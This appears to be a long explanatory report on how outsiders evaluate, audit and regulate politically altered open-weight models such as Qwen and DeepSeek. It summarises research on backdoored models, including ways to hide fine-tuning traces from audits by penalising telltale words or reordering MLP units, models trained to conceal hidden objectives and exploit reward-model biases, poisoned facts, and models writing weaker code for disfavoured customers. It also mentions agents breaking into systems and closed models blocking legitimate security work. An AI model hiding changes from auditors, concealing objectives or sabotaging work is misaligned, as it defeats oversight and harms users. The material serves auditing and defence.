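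A Western origin also doesn't protect a model from other governments' propaganda. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models. Qwen 3.6 Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranked near the top, while the models of the French company Mistral finished in the bottom third. Claude models ranked highest, but a Claude model also did the scoring, so the results may be biased toward them. Disinformation experts had validated its judgments, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

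Some changes that look like overcorrection make a model's answers more accurate. If a model's answer changes from a denial that soldiers killed protesters in 1989 to a description of the killings, it has moved closer to both the evidence and the usual Western account. Overcorrection is a concern mainly on disputed questions, such as sovereignty, and on claims with weak evidence.

### Changes outside politics

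In the *Nature* study mentioned earlier, training on a small dangerous dataset led to dangerous answers on unrelated topics, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The study, from January 2026, tested GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 and noted the effect in other open models, including Llama and DeepSeek, as Colville reports. So the effect doesn't depend on one developer's way of training.

The steering experiment by García-Ferrero and colleagues is more relevant to political changes because it targeted political refusals, and it still made the smaller Qwen models much less safe. Fine-tuning with safety examples may do less harm than steering.

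Small tests are weak evidence that a model is safe. BigBubba passed both of its developer's safety questions, but by the same Wilson formula, its true pass rate could be as low as about 34%. Nous found that Arete can still carry out tasks, which helps show whether it became less capable but doesn't show whether it became less safe.

### Code written for the wrong customer

The coding tests by Booz Allen and CrowdStrike suggest that political context can affect a Chinese model's work even when nobody asks for a political opinion. In Booz Allen's results, published in June 2026, Qwen's code had 2.3 times as many vulnerabilities when the prompt named the US government as the customer. In CrowdStrike's test from November 2025, DeepSeek's code had 1.5 times as many when the customer was an adversary of the Chinese government.

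These figures are relative, so the practical risk depends on how many flaws the models produce otherwise. A rise from 10 flaws to 23 per 100 programs is more serious than a rise from 1 to 2.3. Mentioning a government might also lead a model to write longer or more complicated programs, which contain more flaws for reasons unrelated to politics. To show that politics is the cause, a tester should give the same requests to American models and also name other customers, such as the French or Chinese government. Booz Allen wrote that the Chinese models it tested "should be banned", according to CBS News, but a finding about certain models under certain prompts only weakly supports a ban on Chinese models in general.

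Cybernews reports that Nous cites such studies as an example of what a model's viewpoint can lead to. Yet neither Nous nor Hirundo appears to have published results from repeating the coding test on its altered model. If the same internal signal causes both the censorship and the poor code, removing the censorship might also improve the code. But if the model learned separately to do worse work for adversaries, training it on Chinese history may not change that.

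A repeat of the test would have to measure both the original and altered models on both neutral and political requests. Suppose the original model's code has 10 flaws per 100 programs on neutral requests and 23 when the customer is the US government. If the altered model's figures are 10 and 11, the modifier has nearly solved the problem. If they are 22 and 23, the gap has shrunk just as much, but only because the model now writes worse code on neutral requests.

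### What a fair test would look like

In a fair comparison, each modifier would alter the same version of Qwen, and the tester would run the original and all the altered versions with the same instructions and settings. The prompts would also need to be the same. NewsGuard's audit tested the Chinese models on ten false claims but Western models on only two of them, so the two groups' overall failure rates aren't directly comparable.

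The prompts should include matched questions about other countries, as CTGT's did, and questions unrelated to China. The Estonian test is also useful because its 75 questions come in neutral, biased and manipulative wordings, which show whether a model changes its answers when a user presses it. The tester should ask everything in English, Chinese and at least one language that the modifier didn't use in training. Gurgurov and colleagues note that most research on political bias covers only a narrow set of models and languages.

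Detecting a small difference between two models' scores takes many prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between scores of 2.8% and 4.1%, a tester would need about 3,100 independent prompts for each model. The tester would need fewer if both models got the same prompts, because they could then count the prompts on which only one model fails.

Human raters should score a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and they should include people who disagree about China. A judge model can score the rest if it agrees closely with the humans, and the tester should publish how often they disagree. LatticeFlow AI doesn't use a judge. It breaks the answers of Chinese and Western models into individual claims, measures where they agree, and derives a political scale from the differences. The company says this finds the neutral point instead of imposing one.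 But the midpoint depends on which models the company includes, so adding several more Chinese models could shift it. The method also can't show which models are right, because it only measures how they differ.

Finally, the evaluator should have no stake in the result, which excludes the modifiers and arguably companies that sell protection against biased models. The evaluator should keep some of the prompts secret, because a modifier can train on any question it has seen. Nous Research has published its test, which lets readers examine the questions but also lets the next modifier prepare for them. Publishing half of the prompts and replacing the hidden half each year would let readers examine many of the questions while making it harder for modifiers to train on the rest.

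## Can an outsider find out what was changed?

Anyone who has both the original and the altered weights can see where the model changed, and often what the new training was about. Showing that the change did only what the modifier says is much harder. Four of the eight modifiers in the table don't offer altered weights for the model listed, so outsiders can only test those models with prompts or take the modifier's word.

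As set out at the start, level 1 in the table is a described method, level 2 is downloadable weights, and level 3 is published training data and code. The table has no column for level 4, outside reproduction, because it is not established for any of the eight. Material marked "not established" may still exist.

| Modifier and model | Described method | Altered weights | Training data and code | Level |
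|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiverse Computing, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B | Outline | Private deployment and paid API, no download announced | None announced | 1, plus paid access |
| Hirundo, "Westernized" Qwen | Outline | Planned, release not established | Not established | 1 |
| CTGT, steered DeepSeek distillation | Outline | None exist, since steering leaves the weights alone | Not established | 1 |
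| Perplexity, R1 1776 | Main steps | Yes | Training answers not published, code not established | 2 |
| Microsoft, MAI-DS-R1 | Main steps | Yes | Names the source of its safety examples, release of the political ones not established | 2 |
| Lazarus AI, ReAligned-Qwen3.5 | Stage by stage | Yes | None named, apart from a link to the classifier | 2 |
| Nous Research, Arete-27B | Stage by stage | Yes | Data published, code not established | 2, and part of 3 |
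| Sakana AI, Namazu | Outline | Free chatbot and paid API, no download | Not established | 1, plus access |

The companies that claim the most precise changes publish the least about them. To test Multiverse's claim that it changed only specific weights, an outsider would need both the original and the altered model files. A customer with a private deployment may have the altered file and could run the test if the contract allows it. Lazarus AI and Nous, which don't claim to have confined their changes to particular weights, give outsiders far more to examine. The link to Lazarus AI's classifier lets a critic submit an answer that falsely accuses China and see whether the classifier scores it as good.

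### Where the weights changed

An auditor with both files subtracts one from the other, matrix by matrix:

*ΔW = W_altered − W_original*

The result shows which matrices changed and by how much. Its rank, the smallest number of column-times-row tables that add up to *ΔW*, gives a clue to the method. A single fact edit with ROME gives one matrix a *ΔW* of rank 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. A merged LoRA adapter of the size described earlier gives each matrix it changes a *ΔW* of rank at most 16, while full fine-tuning can produce any rank. Rounding in the saved file adds a little noise, so in practice an auditor counts only the tables clearly larger than the noise.

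*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), a study from Oracle Health AI and two universities, subtracted the weights of Google's Gemma 3 4B from those of MedGemma, a version that Google specialised for medicine. The difference covered 238 matrices in the part of the model that processes text and was spread across the layers. The researchers then added the difference back to the original weights in varying amounts (*W + tΔW*) and tested each resulting model on 1,810 medical questions. Adding the full difference reproduced 97% of MedGemma's gain, and adding it at half strength (*t* = 0.5) reproduced 86%.

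They had less success in finding out which part of the difference mattered. Of the component families they tried, the MLPs reproduced the most when added alone, but the MLPs also make up most of the model. Random selections of weights with a comparable share of the change sometimes did as well or better. The change was similarly broad in a second pair, Qwen2.5 7B and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1. By one measure, the change in each MLP matrix was spread across about 1,522 directions on average, nearly a hundred times the rank of the LoRA adapter in the example.

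The same design could test Multiverse's claim. An auditor would add only the supposedly responsible part of the difference to the original Qwen, which should stop the political refusals, and then remove that part from the altered model, which should bring them back. Adding random parts of the same size to the original should leave the refusals in place. If the random parts worked equally well, Multiverse would have changed the behaviour without locating it.

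Subtracting one model's weights from another's requires matrices that line up, and compression can prevent this. With DeepSeek R1 Slim, an auditor would first have to expand the compressed matrices to their original size, where that is possible.

### What the new training was about

Knowing where the weights changed doesn't tell an auditor what the change means. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, note that weight differences are not generally interpretable. They trained an adapter that makes an altered model describe how it was changed, and the adapter worked in two small demonstrations.

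Comparing the models' internal signals has worked on more models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the signals in the middle layer:

*δ = mean(h_altered − h_original)*

The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but *δ* still revealed what the fine-tuning was about. The researchers converted *δ* into a list of related words. They also made the altered model's answers to everyday requests resemble its training data by adding a multiple of *δ* to the model's signals. When they did this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

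Minder and colleagues tested how much this helps on 33 altered models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A GPT-5 agent received the word lists and steered answers, could ask both the original and the altered model five questions, and had to say what the training was for. It got at least the broad topic right for 91% of the models. The best agent without the signal comparison did so for 39%, although it could ask 50 questions. The agents did much worse on details. Even with the comparison, the agent reached a grade of 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

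The traces are also weaker when the training is broader. When Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 training documents with a tenth as much unrelated text, the traces weakened considerably. With an equal amount, their agents could no longer reliably name even the topic. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot, left little or nothing to detect.

By this standard, Arete is probably a good candidate for the method, since Nous trained it on a narrow set of political subjects. SEA-LION is a poor candidate because it was trained on 100 billion tokens of regional text. Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 is in between because its training data included safety examples. The material that protects a model's other behaviour therefore also makes the political change harder for an outsider to detect.

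### How a modifier could hide the change

Someone who modifies a model can hide the change in ways other than dilution. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared three kinds of audit on the same altered models. They made these models by giving Qwen3.5-4B backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. One model brought up whales whenever the prompt contained a secret code, and another criticised Elon Musk whenever a user asked about him.

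Each audit produces a ranked list of words. The weight comparison builds on *Watch the Weights* (2025), which treats the main directions of *ΔW* as behaviours added by fine-tuning and uses them to monitor a model in operation. Petrowitsch and colleagues estimate how the later layers will change those directions, then translate them into words. The signal comparison is a version of Minder and colleagues' method. The output comparison comes from *Diff Mining* (2026) and looks for words that the altered model has become more likely to write on ordinary text.

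The researchers also trained a second version of each model, with a penalty for giving the telltale words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. The table shows the position of the best-placed whale word among 72,558 words:

| What the auditor compares | Ordinary backdoor | Version trained to hide its traces |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 |
| Internal signals | 2 | 368 |
| Next-word scores | 1 | 8,582 |

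The penalty hid the changes from audits that look for traces on ordinary text, but not from the weight comparison. The weight comparison placed a telltale word among its first ten words for 11 of the 12 models in the main test.

A different trick defeats the weight comparison. The units inside an MLP have no natural order, so a modifier can swap two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the model's answers. Subtraction then compares each swapped unit with the wrong partner and produces large differences. Reordering all the units can hide the real change, but it doesn't affect the signal and output comparisons. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that no single method withstood both tricks, so an auditor should use at least two.

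These rankings make the audits look easier than they are, because the researchers knew which word to look for. In the list for the whale model, "whale" came first, followed by "the", "for" and stray letters. An auditor who doesn't know the answer has to decide which of these words matter.

The words may also show the subject of the training but not its political line. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers. One backdoored model stopped refusing harmful requests when given a code word. The weight comparison ranked refusal words highly for that model, but also for its harmless control. Likewise, a list headed by "Tiananmen" could come from a model trained to describe the killings or from one trained to deny them. The Musk model is easier to interpret because its slant has its own vocabulary, such as "reckless" and "erratic".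 The omissions typical of state framing may not show up in a list of words.

These audits usually produce word lists, but that may change. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns signal differences into sentences. The method identified the secret word for most of the models that researchers had trained to hide one. It did worse than Minder and colleagues' method on models whose narrow training had made them broadly misaligned.

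### Comparing a Chinese model with an American one

An auditor can also compare models from different developers, even though the models' internal signals don't line up. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a program called a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of matching signals from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. A crosscoder learns a common set of features for both models, and their version reserves some features for one model alone.

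One of the features reserved for Qwen tracked alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda, while weakening it produced a more truthful answer instead of the usual refusal. Changing the same feature in Llama had almost no effect. Llama had its own feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. A model built on Qwen3-8B and distilled from DeepSeek also had a Communist Party feature.

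Jiralerspong and Bricken found these features without labelled political data, but they expected to find something like them and filtered the results for worrying topics. Most of the features the method assigned to a single model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five of their training runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in two or three.

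This could help determine whether retraining removes state framing or suppresses it. An auditor could compare Arete with Llama and check whether a Communist Party feature is still there and still changes the answers. Comparing Arete directly with the Qwen it came from may be less reliable, because Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble with before-and-after pairs in early experiments. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) designed a version for such pairs and report that it isolated the directions behind the new behaviour in tests on 10 narrowly trained models.

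### When nobody names the original

All of these comparisons require a second model, and the most direct ones require the original. A company doesn't always name the model it started from. Rakuten AI 3.0 launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, partly funded by a government programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

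A configuration file is a short text file that comes with the weights. It lists the number of layers in the model, the size of the matrices and the type of design the software should load. A match with another model's file is a strong clue that one model was built from the other, but it isn't proof, because a developer could copy a published design and train new weights from scratch.

The weights themselves provide better evidence. An auditor can divide the size of the difference between two matrices by the size of the original:

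*r = ‖W_suspect − W_candidate‖ / ‖W_candidate‖*

Earlier research cited by Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually moves weights only a short distance, so *r* should be close to zero for a descendant. Two unrelated matrices of equal size are nearly perpendicular, which makes *r* about √2, or 1.41. The auditor can try each likely candidate. Reordering the units would spoil this test too, unless the auditor first matched them up again.

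Once an auditor knows the original model, they can use the other methods. For Rakuten's model, they could subtract DeepSeek V3's weights and check whether Rakuten changed the answers on Chinese politics. Rakuten's customers have a reason to care, because they can't tell from a Japanese label that the model may repeat Beijing's positions.

### Finding an edit without the original

One kind of change leaves evidence only in the altered file. In PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration, a security company planted a false fact in an open model that otherwise behaved normally. An ordinary benchmark would be unlikely to catch this, because it would need a question about that particular fact.

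Youssef and colleagues address such cases in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. They edited 600 matrices with ROME and inserted them into the model one at a time, training the rest of the edited layer so that the model would produce the planted answer in response to a fixed, meaningless input. The trained system could then name the planted answer in new edits without being asked about the subject. It was right for 99% of edits to GPT-2 XL, 96% for Llama 3 8B and 91% for Qwen2.5 7B. The auditor has to know which matrix to examine and needs training examples made with a suitable editing method.

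The researchers could often undo the edit as well. They split the edited matrix into ranked tables, as in the compression example, which tends to concentrate the planted fact in the largest few. Removing up to 15 of these tables restored the model's original next word for 94% of edits to GPT-2 XL and 80% for Llama 3, but only 63% for Qwen2.5. In one failure, the repaired Qwen still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series. Youssef and colleagues found no loss of ability in the repaired Llama 3 compared with the edited version.

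These methods wouldn't reveal much about Arete or R1 1776, because fine-tuning on thousands of answers spreads a change over many directions and leaves no single planted answer to read out. An auditor who has the original file also doesn't need to reverse the change, because they can use the original instead.

### Can auditors find an objective nobody told them about?

The eight modifiers in the table announced at least part of what they changed. Unannounced changes are harder to find. For example, a modifier could announce that it removed a model's Chinese restrictions but not that it also gave the model a preference for another government.

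Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team plants an objective in a model and other teams look for it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this. Three of the four teams found the objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), those three relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed. This is a strong argument for level 3, because a modifier that releases only the weights withholds the kind of data that helped the successful teams most.

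Games with human teams are hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and gave it 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, which the researchers had trained it not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared when users discussed specific laws.

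The agent could question the altered model at length but had no original for comparison. It then made ten guesses at what had been changed, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful extra tool had a second model write many varied openings, which the altered model continued as plain text. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that look inside the model helped less on average but still made a difference in some cases. On one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the agent's success rose from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16 when it could see which internal features were active.

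The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received a stronger form of training against confession. On that group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Perplexity and Nous also trained their models on example answers, so a hidden preference added in the same way might be hard to find.

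Sheshadri and colleagues used a small, inexpensive model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. A stronger one would probably do better but still couldn't guarantee a result. If a behaviour appears only after an eight-letter password, the investigator has about 209 billion possible passwords to try, and the model can answer every ordinary test question correctly. Petrowitsch and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that backdoors can in principle be made undetectable. A clean audit is evidence against a hidden change, but it can't rule out one planted by a skilled and determined modifier.

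### What a signature proves

Since inspection has limits, it also matters who made the file. A publisher can establish this with a cryptographic signature:

1. The publisher runs the weights through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.
2. The publisher signs the fingerprint with a private key that nobody else has.
3. A user computes the fingerprint of the downloaded file and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

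If the check succeeds, the holder of that key signed exactly this file, and nobody has altered it since. Users who check the signature could therefore detect a tampered file passed off as the original developer's release. But they can't learn from the signature how the model answers questions. Alibaba could sign a Qwen model that denies the camps in Xinjiang, and Hirundo could sign one that acknowledges them, and both signatures would be valid.

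A modifier could also sign the fingerprints of the original weights, the altered weights and the training data together. It then couldn't later swap the data for a less objectionable set without being detected. The signature still wouldn't prove that the training data produced the altered weights.

To test that, someone has to repeat the training. With Arete, an outsider could fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B on the data Nous published and put the same 803 questions to both models. The weights wouldn't match exactly, because training involves some randomness, and without Nous's code the outsider might have to guess some of the settings. But if the new model's answers changed in the same way, that would be good evidence that the published data account for the change.

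## Who is responsible for an altered model, and what can rules reach?

Suppose a bank's chatbot runs on an altered version of Qwen, downloaded from Hugging Face, and tells a customer that there are no detention camps in Xinjiang. The denial could come from Alibaba's training, the modifier's training or the bank's system prompt. Because both sets of weights are public, anyone can narrow down the source by putting the same question to the original and the altered model, with and without the bank's prompt.

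Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, recommend comparing the altered model with the original. If the original doesn't show the problem under standard test conditions, they consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to whoever customised the model. If both models deny the camps, the fault began with Alibaba. But a modifier that advertised its version as free of state framing would still have made a false claim, and the bank would still have offered the model to customers without checking it.

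The law doesn't assign responsibility this way. The European Union has detailed rules on modified models, but they exempt almost everyone who changes a model's political values. American and Chinese policy is mostly about where a model comes from and who may have it.

### The chain under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus whatever people need to use it, such as a chat window. The "provider" of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name.

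| Party | Example | Usual position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Alibaba | Provider of the model |
| Modifier | Nous Research | Not a provider of the model |
| Hosting site | Hugging Face | Not the provider of a model that someone else uploads |
| Company that offers a chatbot | The bank | Provider of the system |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. A provider outside the EU also needs a representative there. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence, with public weights and no charge, need only the copyright policy and the training summary. This exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the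 AI Act presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps).

The bank has lighter duties. It must tell users they are talking to an AI and make sure its staff know enough about the technology. If it also used the model to decide who gets a loan, the stricter rules for high-risk systems would apply. In July 2026 the EU postponed those rules to December 2027 for such uses, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports.

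The EU AI Act's rules for model providers took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules took effect, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

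### When does a modifier become a provider?

The Act does not settle who must comply when someone fine-tunes another company's model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission takes the view that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

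The Commission's FAQ says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, the duties cover only the modification, so a modifier would have to document what it changed and summarise the data it added. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Arete-27B shows how far below the threshold a political change can be. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Arete has as many parameters as the Qwen model it came from, so only the tokens matter here. Nous trained it on about 26.4 million tokens in two passes, which makes 52.8 million. For the original, take 36 trillion tokens, the figure Alibaba gave for the older Qwen3 models, as a stand-in:

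*52,800,000 / 36,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000015*

That is about 1.5 parts in a million, and the threshold is roughly 230,000 times higher. To reach it, Nous would have had to go through its data about 450,000 times instead of twice. Even if the stand-in figure were a hundred times too high, Arete would still be more than 2,000 times below the threshold.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Arete, that gives 6 × 27 billion × 52.8 million, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is still about 3,900 times below the threshold.

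Much larger projects also fall short of the Commission's criterion. AI Singapore started from Qwen3 and trained SEA-LION on more than 100 billion tokens, but that was only about 0.3% of Qwen3's original training. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls forward-looking, and says it may change its approach.

Hacker and Holweg propose another way to assign responsibility, based on the model's name. Under the Act, a company that puts its own brand on a high-risk system becomes responsible for it, and they argue that the same should apply to general-purpose models. In their example, a firm called Prompt Company would become a provider if it offered "PromptCompany-GPT", but could avoid this by calling the model "UnicornGPT". By that logic, Rakuten would be responsible for Rakuten AI 3.0 if it offered the model in Europe, while Nous might avoid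 responsibility because it called its model Arete. The argument has some merit because customers do rely on brands, but it makes responsibility depend on a name, which has no effect on the model's answers.

### Why compute misses a change of values

The Commission set its threshold on the expectation that a modification this large will significantly change the model. It may well do so, but a much smaller modification can too. Teaching a model a new language or a new science takes a lot of text, but as Arete shows, it takes very little to change which of several familiar accounts of an event the model gives by default. The threshold could also apply to a developer that trains a model on trillions of tokens of computer code without changing its politics.

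The rules hardly reach other methods. A ROME edit needs only a short optimisation and one formula. Activation steering needs no further training, and *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a technique that doesn't modify the underlying model. Under that classification, CTGT's steering didn't modify the model, although the steered model answered far more sensitive questions.

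The wording of the test is another obstacle. Generality and capabilities don't measure a model's political line. Systemic risk could include harm to fundamental rights or to society, but Arete's Qwen, whose training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb above, is probably too small for the Act to presume such a risk. The Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether free or paid, so a hobbyist who uploads an adapter may not have to comply.

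### Could regulators measure the change in behaviour instead?

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a "consequence scan", a structured check for new risks. If the scan found a major risk, the modifier would become a provider, however little compute it had used. Their example is someone who fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. Under the compute threshold alone, nobody would have to evaluate the result.

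The proposal suits hate speech better than political slant, because applying it to slant requires someone to decide which slants are a major risk. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already list the political content that a model must not produce. A European list would presumably be shorter and easier to challenge in court, but officials would still be judging political opinions.

Pacchiardi and colleagues, who wrote their study for the Commission's research centre, look for a measure of how far an altered model has moved from the original. They prefer to score both models on a set of broad abilities and add up the differences:

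*d = |O₁ − A₁| + |O₂ − A₂| + … + |Oₙ − Aₙ|*

Here *O* stands for the original model's scores and *A* for the altered model's. An altered Qwen that reasons and writes as well as the original would have a *d* close to zero, even if its answers about Tiananmen have changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave measuring tendencies to future work.

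They also describe a measure that compares the two models question by question:

*κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)*

In its simplest form, *c_obs* is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the models agree, and *c_exp* is the share expected by chance, given how often each model is right. A *κ* of 1 means the models always agree, and a *κ* of 0 means they agree no more often than two independent models would.

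In an invented example, a test has two-choice questions about Chinese politics. The original model gets 78% right, and the altered model gets those right and most of the others too, for a total of 99%. They agree on 79% of the questions (78% both right, 1% both wrong). Chance agreement is 0.78 × 0.99 + 0.22 × 0.01, or about 0.774, so *κ* is about 0.07. On a general knowledge test, both models get 80% right and agree on 97% of the questions. Chance agreement is then 0.68, and *κ* is about 0.91. The same altered model can therefore look almost unrelated to the original on a political test and almost identical to it on a general one.

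This measure could be useful for political changes because it captures the size of a change regardless of its direction. Training a model to acknowledge the killings of 1989 can change it by the same amount as training a model to deny them. A regulator could require disclosure from anyone whose model differs enough from the original, without ruling on which account is better. Officials would still have to choose the questions, and the formula needs an answer key to correct for chance. A plain count of changed answers would not need a key.

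Liability law offers a different approach. Hacker and Holweg argue that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer and may have to pay for harm that a defect causes. This could matter for a model that gives dangerous medical advice. It is less likely to help with a slanted answer about Taiwan, because a reader would find it hard to show what harm the answer did.

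### American policy: origin, openness and neutrality

In Washington, the argument in 2026 has been over whether to ban Chinese models or restrict them, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Either policy would need a rule for altered versions. A ban on everything built on Chinese weights would cover Arete, ReAligned and Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1, which American companies made partly to remove Chinese state framing. If the ban covered only models that Chinese companies publish, a lightly altered copy under an American name would be legal. Judging by Rakuten's model, such a copy could easily pass as a domestic product until someone inspected its files.

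More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, defended open weights in a letter in July 2026. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to respond with a ban. They argued that open models increase transparency, help people find and fix vulnerabilities, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. Hugging Face, for example, used open-weight models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after closed models misclassified some of its work as an attack and blocked it.

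Anthropic did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

For political changes, the letter's point about transparency is partly right. Nobody outside Alibaba could have compared Qwen with its altered versions if the weights had been secret. But public weights don't make a model's behaviour easy to understand. In the auditing game described earlier, the teams that succeeded relied heavily on training data. The companies were defending open weights, a much weaker form of openness than open data.

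The US government has also tested Chinese models itself. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. Anyone who modifies a model could run the same kind of test before and after making changes.

Federal purchasing rules apply to American and Chinese models alike. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This is awkward for companies such as Nous and Hirundo, which both openly say they aimed for Western values or standards. A vendor that made the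 same changes and called them technical neutrality might find it easier to sell to the government. Agencies that want honest suppliers should treat a published political aim as disclosure and count it in the vendor's favour.

### China may limit the supply

Chinese authorities have sent mixed signals about open models. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without attaching conditions, while the planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems. China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of an organisation in Shanghai that will promote Chinese AI abroad.

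In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November that the draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of language models that the authorities consider "world-leading". Developers have already become more careful. Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models, and Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

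The proposal is aimed at cyberattacks, but it would also affect people who want to remove political restrictions. Foreign customers can use a model without public weights only through a service run by the developer or its partners. They can write a system prompt, but they can't retrain the model on new answers about Xinjiang or compare its weights with another version. The proposal could therefore leave users abroad with capable, censored models that they can't alter.

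Limits on future exports won't affect the models people already have. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. Nous could still retrain Qwen3.8-27B if Alibaba withdrew it tomorrow. Over time, though, the limits would force modifiers to work with ageing Chinese models or switch to open models from elsewhere, which have fewer Chinese restrictions to remove.

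### Tamper resistance would protect censorship too

Open access lets people remove state censorship from a model, but it also lets them add a slant, as PoliTune showed, or a hidden falsehood, as PoisonGPT showed. People can also remove safeguards against dangerous requests. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face using a search term for versions that no longer refuse requests.

Some researchers hope to make weights resist unwanted changes. Casper and colleagues reviewed this work in March 2026 and found that the results are still weak. Further training has consistently undone the leading fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Papers that introduce a new defence often report that it withstands thousands of training examples or more. But when other researchers attack these defences, the best last only several hundred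 steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

A safeguard that withstands a few hundred training steps would probably not have stopped any of the companies in this field. Arete's training would have taken about 825 steps if each step covered 64,000 tokens, which is an assumption. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

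Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the ten most downloaded language models released in 2025, one from each organisation, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1. None of the documentation mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported testing the effects of tampering with its model. The developers may have done more than they documented.

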